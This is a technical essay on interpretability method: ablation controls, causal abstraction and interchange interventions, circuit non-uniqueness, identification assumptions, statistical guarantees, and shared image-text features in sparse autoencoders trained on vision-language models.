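The image regions clearly matter to the classifier, but no single feature decides the answer. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several features and positions, and that removing one feature may underestimate the role of the broader concept. Self-repair by later layers is unlikely, because only averaging over positions and the classifier itself come after the edited layer. Averaging also explains why removing a feature at one of 49 positions does so little. If the remaining steps are close to linear, the damage from removing a group of related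 features should roughly equal the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, without revealing a large hidden effect as with max(a, b).

Removing a feature shouldn't be expected to match the effect of blurring a region, because blurring changes every feature there, including ones unrelated to landing gear or windows. Counting changed predictions is also a coarse measure. Removing the feature with the largest effect, which responded to wings and engines of the Boeing 747, lowered the correct class's lead over the closest competing class by 0.35 without changing any prediction.

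Removing random SAE features had almost exactly zero effect. This is a weak control because Sharma did not match the random features on activity, and most of the SAE's 8,192 features should be inactive on any given patch.

### Large effects and matched controls

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* used a better control. In one of its tasks, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of arbitrary words, and Gemma-2-2B has to find one of these pairs in a longer list and give its label. The experimenters selected nine SAE features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts and removed them together at the last token. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they removed 20 other sets of nine features, one set at a time, accuracy averaged 93.6%. These sets were matched to the original nine on how often and how strongly they were active.

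The intact model scored 100% because the test included only prompts it had answered correctly. Any edit was therefore likely to lower accuracy, by about 6 points judging from the controls. The other 75 points of the drop are strong evidence that this set of features matters more than its activity alone would suggest. As the paper notes, the result does not show that each of the nine features is necessary.

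These results also do not show that the features are specific to finding labels. The published overlap between tasks implies that four of the nine features were also among the five selected for a task of copying word sequences. These features may support something the model needs for any answer based on the prompt. Using control features with similar activity does not rule this out, because the controls may play no part in any such task. Testing it requires removing the same nine features while the model performs an unrelated task.

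Li and Subramani ran this kind of comparison for circuits in five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They used two attribution methods to find the circuits. Their specificity gap is the accuracy a model loses on a task when they remove that task's circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses on the same task when they remove the other tasks' circuits.

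| Circuits made of | Gap, first method | Gap, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

On five of the six tasks, removing the circuit of heads and MLPs did clearly more harm than removing matched random sets, so the circuits passed the test of necessity. But with the first method, removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own, because the circuits share most of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Comparing a circuit with random sets can't reveal this overlap, because it tests only whether the circuit matters more than an average set of components, and components that every task needs will always pass.

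In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features behaved much like neurons, with a gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. They also shared the neurons' main weakness, since few of them recur from one example of a task to the next. With the first method, the neurons shared by at least half of a task's examples typically made up 3.9% of the circuit for a single example. A set of features may therefore be specific to addition without describing how the model does most additions.

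### Matching the size of the edit

An edit can also do harm simply because it is large or falls at a sensitive place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* tests for this in an image classifier that combines attention and Mamba blocks. Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds x̄ − x to the residual stream. In one control, the experimenters instead added this vector with its coordinates shuffled, which preserves its length and where it is added but breaks its relation to what the block computed. In another, they flipped the signs of random coordinates.

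On 50,000 images, removing a block from the smallest model lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled control lowered it by almost the same amount. Averaged over the blocks, the difference was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. The test can detect a difference, because in two attention-only models real ablations lowered accuracy more than their controls did, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point in Swin-T.

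MambaVision's difference is tiny partly because there was little damage to explain. The content-dependent share of the damage was 0.20, close to Swin-T's 0.24 but far below DeiT-Small's 0.91. The blocks' content still matters. Removing all the attention blocks at once caused a loss of 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. A control with equally large and similarly aligned edits caused a loss of only 7.8 points.

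For SAE features, a matched control involves several choices.

1. Choose control features that are active on a similar share of the test tokens, and edit the same layer and positions.
2. Match the typical size of their codes when they are active.
3. Measure the length of the whole edit at each token and match that too. Nine edits of length 1 add up to a length of 3 if their directions are perpendicular, but to 6.7 if every pair has a cosine of 0.5.
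4. Repeat the control many times. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks seemed to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points with one shuffle, but these shrank to between 0 and 0.09 with ten.

Another control subtracts a random direction of the same length, which matches the size exactly. But later layers may hardly respond to random directions, so the real ablation can easily have a larger effect than this control. A random edit can also be unnaturally harmful. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled control caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation only 1.4, probably because shuffling moved large values into coordinates where values are normally small.

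Even with a control matched in all these ways, the removed features may carry a second, correlated concept, or later layers may be more sensitive to their directions for reasons unrelated to the task. Gong and colleagues also matched on the damage itself. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 closest to the name-copying heads in effect on the task, effect on the whole output and depth in the network. Removing these sets revealed the backup heads no better than chance (AUC 0.40), which shows that the result depends on which heads were removed and not on how much damage the removal did. A similar control for a feature would be a set of features whose removal does equal damage to the task in question. If removing the feature then does much less damage to other tasks than removing the control set, the feature's effect is specific to the tasks tested.

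## From an effect to a claim about mechanism

Suppose a researcher removes a feature labelled "plural subject" from a language model, using a sensible replacement value and matched controls, and the model stops preferring "are" to "is" after "The teachers". To conclude that the model uses this feature to choose the verb, the researcher needs five premises, and good evidence for one may do little to support the others.

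| Premise | How it can be false | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changed the output | The change is noise, or any edit of that size would cause it | Null edits, matched control features, repeated runs |
| The edit changed only the named variable | The direction also carries a correlated concept | Conditional ablation, tests of other attributes |
| The effect took a route that the unmodified network uses | The edit activated a dormant pathway | Whole-state patching, tests of single routes |
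| No rival account predicts the same result | A different variable or algorithm would produce the same effect | Patches for which the accounts predict different outputs |
| The finding holds beyond the tested inputs | The effect exists only in a subgroup | New inputs, separate results for subgroups, statistical bounds |

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's mechanistic role similarly. They count a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. They consider the evidence stronger when a study also uses inputs that differ only in meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests alternative pathways or the dependencies in a circuit. The controls in the earlier sections mostly concern the edit and the route by which it takes effect, so rival explanations and the scope of the claim need more attention here.

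### Causal abstraction

To rule out a rival account, a researcher has to state both accounts precisely enough to predict different results. *Causal Abstraction* offers a way to do this by comparing two causal models. The low-level model is the network itself, and the high-level model is the hypothesis, a short algorithm whose variables have a meaning.

An alignment connects the two. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of network values, together with a rule for translating those values into a value of the variable. Network values outside these groups play no part in the hypothesis. The groups must not overlap, but they can consist of directions instead of neurons if the researcher rotates the state first. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two respond alike to matching interventions:

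translation of (network after the edit) = algorithm after the matching edit

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about shapes. The input is four shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does:

Y₁ = (x₁ equals x₂)

Y₂ = (x₃ equals x₄)

Z = (Y₁ equals Y₂)

The first input, called the base, is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square). Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is False. The second input, called the source, is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), which makes Y₁ false. If we run the algorithm on the base but give Y₁ its value from the source, Y₁ and Y₂ are both false and the answer becomes True. The matching edit in the network, called an interchange intervention or activation patch, copies the values aligned with Y₁ from the source run into the base run. The network passes this test if its answer also becomes True. Geiger and colleagues built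 a small network by hand for this task and checked every combination of base and source for three shapes. The network agreed with the algorithm on all 6,561 combinations with one source and all 531,441 with two.

For a trained network, agreement is usually partial, and researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, as they do for DAS.

The three-variable model of ablation mentioned earlier is a very small high-level model of this kind. With X as the input, Y as the output and S as the on-off variable, it is

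Y = the network's usual output for X, if S = 0

Y = the degraded output for X, if S = 1

The model has no variable for the concept and its possible values, such as singular and plural, so it can correctly predict the damage from an ablation no matter what the component represents. Geiger and colleagues use the same kind of model for causal scrubbing, a more elaborate method that replaces activations with ones from inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. Causal scrubbing never intervenes on the hypothesis's own variables to compare the results.

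### Two hypotheses that ablation cannot separate

Suppose a network rates the phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". Let a be 1 if the phrase contains "good" and −1 if it contains "bad", and let n be −1 if the phrase contains "not" and 1 otherwise. The network outputs a × n, so "not bad" is rated 1. There are two hypotheses about h, the value of a feature in the middle of the network.

- **Phrase hypothesis:** h = an. The feature represents the sentiment of the whole phrase, and the later layers copy it to the output.
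- **Adjective hypothesis:** h = a. The feature represents the sentiment of the adjective, and a later layer multiplies it by n, which reaches that layer separately.

If the four phrases are equally common, the mean of h is zero under both hypotheses. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the phrase "good".

| Edit | Output under the phrase hypothesis | Output under the adjective hypothesis |
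|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| h set to zero, which is also its mean | 0 | 0 |
| h taken from a random phrase | 1 or −1, equally often | 1 or −1, equally often |
| h taken from "not bad" | 1 | −1 |
| h taken from "not good" | −1 | 1 |

For all four phrases, zero and mean ablation give the same result under both hypotheses. Even resampling cannot distinguish the hypotheses if the researcher records only how often the output changes. An interchange test can use the same runs, but it compares each output with the prediction for that source.

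Ablating the route that carries n would also help distinguish the hypotheses, because it would have an effect only under the adjective hypothesis. Recording h on "not bad" would help too, because h would have different values under the different hypotheses. But a recording does not show what the later layers do with h, whereas the patch tests both what the feature represents and how those layers use it.

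The choice of pairs also matters. If the adjective hypothesis is true, it correctly predicts the outputs for all 16 combinations of base and source, while the phrase hypothesis correctly predicts only the 8 in which both phrases contain "not" or neither does. A researcher who tested only "good" and "bad" would find perfect accuracy for both hypotheses. A high score is therefore evidence against a rival hypothesis only if the test includes pairs for which the rival predicts a different output.

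### Testing the routes between features

Many claims about mechanism involve several features, for example that a feature for plural subjects makes a feature for plural verbs more active, which makes the output "are" more likely. Showing that each feature affects the output does not establish that the first acts through the second, because each might affect the output separately.

Path patching tests a single connection. The researcher chooses a sender, here the subject feature, and a receiver, here the verb feature.

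1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record both runs.
2. Run the base again with the sender at its source value. Hold the other components between sender and receiver at their base values, and record the value that the receiver takes.
3. Run the base once more with the sender unedited and the receiver set to the value from step 2.

Any change in the last run's output must have passed from the sender to the receiver by the route left open. *Causal Abstraction* treats this as a nested interchange intervention, because the patched value comes from a run that was itself patched.

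Nobody can do this for every pair of features in a network, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects with gradients. To build a sparse feature circuit, they treat each SAE code and each SAE error as a node in the network's computation. They estimate every node's effect, keep the nodes whose effects are above a threshold, and then do the same for the connections between them. By the chain rule, the first-order effect of one direct connection is the product of the change in the sender, the receiver's sensitivity to the sender, and the output's sensitivity to the receiver. If an ablation lowers the sender by 2, the receiver changes by 0.5 per unit of the sender, and the output changes by 0.3 per unit of the receiver, then the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.3.

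They then test the resulting circuit C as a whole. With m(C) as the model's score when everything outside the circuit has its mean value, the faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the empty circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the full preference for the right verb. Marks and colleagues also calculate this score for everything except the circuit, where a value near zero suggests that no other part of the model can do the job. Removing a few feature nodes was enough to eliminate the model's performance, compared with hundreds of neurons.

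One case study examined sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". The circuit found in Pythia-70M appeared to have two routes. In the first, features that detect the subject's number promote matching verb forms directly. In the second, features that detect the end of the relative clause help move the number information to that position. The circuit overlapped considerably with the one for phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", which is some evidence that the model handles both structures in the same way.

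This account is much more specific than a list of important features. But Marks and colleagues had to set a high threshold to make the circuit small enough to read, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so most of the model's preference depended on nodes outside the diagram. The connections are also gradient estimates. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard such estimates as a way to choose candidates, and ask for direct tests of the proposed dependencies before anyone claims a directed circuit.

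### Many explanations with perfect scores

A more fundamental objection is that more than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

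Researchers found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each subnetwork had about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms had perfect interchange scores, in 159 placements altogether. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found by starting from subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

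These networks had only four distinct inputs apart from noise, so the data placed few constraints on an explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates. Richer tasks may therefore help, but when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

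An alignment map can rewrite a network's state in new coordinates before patching, then convert it back. DAS allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task has a perfect interchange score in every network that meets five assumptions.

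- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Two different inputs never produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give the algorithm's variables separate places in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The example about "good" and "bad" shows how a map can achieve this. Suppose the adjective hypothesis is true, so the state consists of a and n. A map can rewrite (a, n) as (an, n) without losing information, because multiplying an by n gives a again. Patching the new first coordinate and converting back makes the output equal to the source's rating for all 16 pairs. This gives the false phrase hypothesis a perfect score, which it could not get from any patch along a single direction of the original state. The map does the multiplication that the phrase hypothesis attributes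 to the network's earlier layers.

Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm for the two-name task with Pythia language models. Nonlinear maps scored perfectly even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

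One reply is to restrict the maps. *Causal Abstraction* leaves the choice open and treats the usefulness of any particular way of dividing up a network as an empirical hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that every network implements every algorithm if the translation between them is unconstrained. It relates this problem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle against loose definitions of implementing a computation. Sutter and colleagues consider linear maps reasonable when there is independent reason to think a network represents the relevant features linearly. But they say they cannot justify this preference formally, and they report that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself did on the task.

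A more practical reply is to test the map on new material. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The learned maps scored poorly on test sentences containing names that were absent from training, which is good evidence that they had partly memorised the names. Testing on new material is not a complete safeguard, because the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, even in random networks.

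The theorem is a weaker objection to ablating an ordinary SAE feature, because SAE training does not fit the feature's direction to the output. However, searching a large dictionary for the best match still allows some fitting of this kind.

Some of these alternatives are compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a circuit must have several interpretations, because an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail. For example, "It compares the two pairs" and a list of the neurons that do so can both be right. Two accounts at the same level conflict if they place a variable in different parts of the network or give it a different role. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where the network represents each high-level variable.

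Recent work suggests that the problem also occurs in pretrained language models, though it may be less extreme than in toy models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found signs of non-uniqueness in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but leaves open whether circuits made of SAE features have the same problem. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits obtained through different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable, so they differed in more than description.

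### Stating the assumptions

When evidence fits several explanations, singling one out requires further assumptions, a step statisticians call identification. Lin and Liu (2026), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers often report a validation score, such as faithfulness or interchange accuracy, when they should state these assumptions. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components include all the relevant causal routes, the patch does not activate dormant routes, and the output measure captures the behaviour in question. For sparse autoencoders, one assumption they list is that the dictionary matches the features the network actually has.

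Some researchers want papers to say whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test or stress-test at least one, and explain what would follow if an assumption failed. Econometricians already do roughly this.

One coder examined ten papers, chosen to cover four research methods, to show that the gap exists. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, three did so with caveats, and two clearly distinguished them. Lin and Liu say the sample is too small and too deliberately chosen to estimate how common the practice is.

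Two coders then rated 30 papers. They agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for whether a paper substituted a score for an assumption. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as making this substitution, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. Agreement between a later recoding and the stricter results was even lower, with kappas of 0.08 and 0.25.

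Lin and Liu consider their most robust finding to be that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section. It seems less robust than they suggest, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details of each paper, and an abstract would rarely reveal such a section. The evidence about full texts comes from the ten papers. The argument for disclosure does not depend on these counts, because a reader needs to know the assumptions behind a causal claim even if most papers already state them. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the sections could become boilerplate. A numbered assumption is useful mainly if the paper also says what result would count against it.

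### Averages and adaptive tests

An explanation can be right for some inputs and wrong for others. If ablating a feature lowers the output by 2 on half of the prompts and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is −1, which does not match the effect on any prompt. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an undated informal note, describes an SAE feature that appeared important for the task with two names in an average over all the prompts. Its activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first in the sentence. The note also describes a steering vector whose average effect increased smoothly with its strength, although it pushed a substantial share of examples in the wrong direction.

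The note recommends reporting the variance along with the average. A high variance is a warning, but it does not show which inputs differ. Researchers can report the two sentence orders separately if they have reason to expect a difference. If they search many subgroups for one that stands out, some will differ by chance.

The choice of examples can also change the explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones, or adding and removing a few, can make a search find a substantially different circuit. A claim about how a network handles plural subjects therefore needs support from sentences that were not used to find the circuit.

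Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides statistical guarantees for such tests. The starting point is to write the reported number as an explicit estimand:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is an input from a stated distribution, I is an intervention from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed average is within

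√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this requires 738 tests.

Researchers often look at the results as they arrive and stop once the score is convincing, which invalidates this guarantee. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest version replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), and after 738 tests its margin is about 0.11. A version that adapts to the variance of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

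Researchers also tend to look for more failures of a kind they have already seen. Suppose an explanation fails only on one difficult type of input, which makes up 10% of the target distribution. If half of the tests come from the target distribution and half are deliberately difficult, 55% of them will fail. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each test by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the test distribution. A difficult test has a weight of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, and the weighted failure rate is the correct 10% on average. Drawing half of the tests from the target distribution also limits every weight to at most 2.

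Asiaee applied the method to simplified models of an image classifier and to circuits in GPT-2 small. The method certified some high scores and showed that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. The results also depended on the distribution of interventions. For example, swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests a weaker claim than swapping it with probability 0.5.

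These guarantees concern sampling error and cover only the stated distributions. A certified average can still mask a different effect in a subgroup unless the researcher estimates that subgroup's effect separately. The guarantees would also hold if a dormant pathway produced the same effect every time.

### When control is enough

Some researchers reply that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control a model, even if it isn't the unique, true one. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and place the defence of DAS against the charge of illusion partly within it, because a direction that reliably changes the output is useful regardless of how it does so. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise accept that a feature can remain useful for control when its mechanistic interpretation fails.

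Marks and colleagues show what control can achieve. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender and profession always went together. On balanced data it was right 61.9% of the time, and only 24.4% of the time for the worst combination of gender and profession. A person then inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and marked those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Ablating these features raised the two figures to 88.5% and 76.0%, and further training raised them to 93.1% and 89.0%. They could test the practical goal directly on balanced data, so they didn't need to prove that the features were the network's only representation of gender.

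The pragmatic view is convincing for a goal like this one, where researchers can measure success on the inputs they care about. The same result would not support a claim that the edited classifier contains no information about gender, since other features may carry it without affecting these predictions. It also would not show that the edit will work for other professions, or that the features affect the classifier because they represent gender rather than something correlated with it.

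Monitoring requires more than control does. Someone monitoring the original classifier might take zero codes on the features that were ablated to mean that gender played no part in a decision. That follows only if every route by which gender can affect the output passes through those features, on the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Successful ablation shows that the features matter on the tested inputs, but on other inputs gender could influence the answer by another route while the codes are zero.

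## What cross-modal processing means and what shared features show

Claims about mechanism are harder to state precisely for a model that handles more than one modality, or kind of data, such as images and text. Suppose an SAE feature in a vision-language model is active both on photographs of eyes and on sentences about eyes, and ablating it changes the model's answers. The claim that the model processes the concept "eye" across images and text could then mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

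### Four claims about a shared feature

- **Shared activity.** The feature is active on both images and text. Researchers call such a feature bimodal.
- **Shared information.** Its activity means the same thing in both modalities, for example that an eye is present.
- **Shared use.** The same later computation depends on the feature in both modalities.
- **Cross-modal processing.** Information from one modality affects how the network handles the other, or what it answers in the other.

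A feature can be active in both modalities without carrying the same information. For example, one direction could be active on photographs of river banks and on sentences about savings banks. Estimates of how common this is depend on the test. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined 5,000 SAE features in LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. A larger model described features separately from the images and the texts that activated them most, and 249 features received both descriptions. Lanza and colleagues counted a feature as multimodal if two measures of similarity between its descriptions both exceeded a threshold. Of the 249 features, 223 passed at a threshold of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. Even these counts may be too high, because the larger model also saw the accompanying text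 when it described the images and the accompanying image when it described the text, which could make the two descriptions more alike.

Shared information does not guarantee shared use. Let e be 1 if an eye is present and 0 otherwise, and let m be 1 on image tokens and −1 on text tokens. Two later units compute

u = max(0, e + m − 1)

v = max(0, e − m − 1)

On image tokens, u equals e and v is always 0, and on text tokens their values are swapped. The direction for e carries the same information in both modalities, and removing it changes the output in both, but no later unit uses it in both. Removing u instead would affect only images, which would show that the two modalities use separate routes.

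A network can use the same feature for images and text without any cross-modal processing. Suppose a single unit, max(0, e), activates for every image patch that shows an eye and every word that refers to one, and the network processes each token separately. The same computation then serves both modalities, but nothing in the image affects how the network processes the text.

Cross-modal processing doesn't require a bimodal feature either. To answer a question about a photograph, a network could use attention to turn a feature found only on image tokens into a different feature found only on text tokens. A count of bimodal features therefore doesn't show whether a network does cross-modal processing, or how much it does.

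### Features shared by prose, ASCII art and SVG code

*Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, reports a search for features that respond to the same concept in several formats, including prose, ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) and SVG (a language that describes drawings as shapes with coordinates). The researchers generated smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, removed all comments that could identify the parts, and recorded SAE features from a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. One feature was active on the eyes in both faces and on descriptions of eyes in several languages.

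Whether this feature responds to a character or shape depends on the context. It activated on two @ signs below a forehead made of an underscore and slashes, but not on an @ sign alone. In SVG, the small circles for the eyes activated it only when they came after a larger circle for the face. The activity disappeared when Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes above the rest of a complete face. Details such as the colour of the circles and the number of characters in each line also affected the feature's activity.

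The more advanced Claude Sonnet 4.5 had features for eyes, mouths and noses that were active on both an SVG dog and the ASCII face. The order of the code mattered here too, because a language model processes tokens in order and only the code before a shape can affect the features on that shape. In a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes in the code and activated no nose feature until the researchers moved it after the eyes. When they moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes, the mouth feature became most active on the dog's red collar. These results are good evidence of shared information, but the mouth feature responds to what looks like a mouth in context and can be wrong.

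They then gave Sonnet 4.5 the SVG code for a smiling face and asked for a similar drawing. Without steering, the model drew another smile. Steering negatively on a feature called "say smile" produced a frown, and a weaker intervention produced a straight mouth. The same feature turned the smile in the ASCII face into a frown. Steering positively on "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. The researchers had found these features from the model's activity on plain sentences, so features found in prose can affect the shapes in a drawing.

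Tarng and colleagues use the term "motor features" for features, such as "say smile", that directly make related words more likely. Motor features steered drawings better than perceptual features, which are active on input that shows the concept. The feature that detects smiles in a drawing may therefore not be the one that helps to produce them. Likewise, a perceptual feature that is active in several formats and a motor feature that can steer several formats may be different features, so evidence about one cannot replace missing evidence about the other.

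The note reports steering but no ablation. Negative steering pushes the state past the point where the feature contributes nothing, so the frown does not show what removal would do. With a smiling face in the prompt, the model could have copied the curve's coordinates without using a smile feature. In that case, ablating "say smile" might leave the smile in place.

All of the modalities in these experiments are text. The model receives prose, ASCII art and SVG code as the same kind of token, without an image encoder, so the results do not show that photographs and sentences share features. Tarng and colleagues also leave open how the features become active, including what computation turns low-level text into a concept such as "eye". Answering that question would help show whether the different formats activate the shared features through the same computation or through different ones.

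### Single-modality features and bridges

Shared-embedding models such as CLIP and SigLIP take real images as input. Two groups trained SAEs on these models' embeddings and reached different conclusions about which features connect the modalities.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, used 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from each of four models. They trained each SAE on both modalities together, with reconstruction as the goal and a limit on the number of active features. To see where a feature k is active, they computed its modality score:

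E_image[z_k] / (E_image[z_k] + E_text[z_k])

A feature with a mean code of 0.3 on images and 0.1 on text has a score of 0.75. A score near 1 means the feature is active almost only on images, and a score near 0 means it is active almost only on text. Most features scored near 0 or 1. The pattern was even stronger when Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each feature by its mean code, which they call its energy.

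This result comes from many features that are largely stable. In SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of the total energy. Across SAEs trained from different random seeds, the average similarity of matched directions was 0.16 for the whole dictionary but 0.92 for the top 512. The high-energy features also stayed much the same when the training data ranged from five images per caption to five captions per image.

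Many of the single-modality features nevertheless had directions that distinguished images from text poorly. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the step that makes the codes sparse. For example, states for dogs might have a value of 1 along a direction for images and 0.6 for captions. If the SAE's code is the amount by which this value exceeds 0.8, the code is 0.2 for images and zero for captions. The feature then looks specific to images, and ablating it would leave the captions' states unchanged, even though both modalities vary along its direction.

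If most features are active in only one modality, pairs of them must do much of the work of matching images with captions. The bridge score measures how much a pair contributes:

B_ij = E[z_i(image) z_j(caption)] (d_i · d_j)

The average is over matching images and captions. A pair of features scores highly if they are often active together and have similar directions. For example, an image feature for surfboards had bridges to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

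Leaving aside any constant offset, the bridge scores of all feature pairs add up to the average dot product between the reconstructed embeddings of matching images and captions. But a model can match an image with its caption only if they are more similar than the wrong image-caption pairs. Suppose one feature has a code of 1 on every image, another has a code of 1 on every caption, and their directions have a cosine of 0.5. Their bridge score is 0.5, but they add the same 0.5 to the similarity of every image-caption pair, right or wrong, so they don't help the model find the right caption.

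### Equal energy and the modality gap

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from an assumption about what a shared concept should look like. A feature for a shared concept should have the same energy, here the average squared code, in both modalities:

E_image[z_k²] = E_text[z_k²]

Equal energy does not by itself establish shared information. A feature could be active on half of the images and half of the captions but never on an image and its own caption, and it would still meet the condition. The training method that Dhimoïla and colleagues use is stricter. It adds a small reward for similarity between the codes of matching images and captions:

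loss = reconstruction loss − β × average cosine(codes of image, codes of its caption)

They set β to about 0.0001 so that reconstruction remained the main goal. They tested this aligned SAE on artificial data with known features. When shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, as assumed, it recovered the true pattern of activity with an accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for an ordinary SAE. When the directions differed, both reached about 0.82, so the reward did no visible harm.

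They then trained both kinds of SAE on a million embeddings from each of six models. The alignment ratio in the table compares how much bimodal and single-modality features contribute to the similarity of matching pairs. A value above 1 means that bimodal features contribute more. The last two columns show how much retrieval (finding the right caption or image) worsens when the single-modality features are removed.

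| Model | Alignment ratio, ordinary SAE | Alignment ratio, aligned SAE | Recall lost, ordinary SAE | Recall lost, aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP-L | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

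Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that bimodal features carry all the alignment between modalities and that removing the other features does no harm. The table supports this well for five of the models, but the loss of 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model is hard to dismiss. They also say the alignment ratio rose more than tenfold across models, but it did so only in that CLIP model. In the rest, it rose by factors of 1.6 to 3.9.

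Removing the single-modality features also nearly closed the modality gap, the separation between the regions where image and text embeddings lie. The gap can close without affecting retrieval. For example, suppose an embedding has three coordinates, one each for shared, image-only and text-only content. A photograph of a dog is (1, 2, 0), its caption is (1, 0, 2), and a caption about something else is (0.2, 0, 2). The photograph's dot products with the captions are 1 and 0.2. Deleting the last two coordinates leaves both dot products unchanged but reduces the distance between the photograph and its own caption from 2.83 to 0. An older remedy, shifting the average image and the average caption to the same point, left the two groups of embeddings clearly separated in CLIP and made retrieval worse.

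The training goal partly explains why the two groups reached different answers. The reward for similar codes encourages an SAE to use one feature for both modalities, while reconstruction alone does not. This can't be the whole explanation, because even with the ordinary SAEs in the table, bimodal features accounted for most of the alignment in four of the six models. Dhimoïla and colleagues also used a different collection of images and captions and a different type of SAE, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next. The number of bimodal features a researcher finds therefore depends partly on the SAE.

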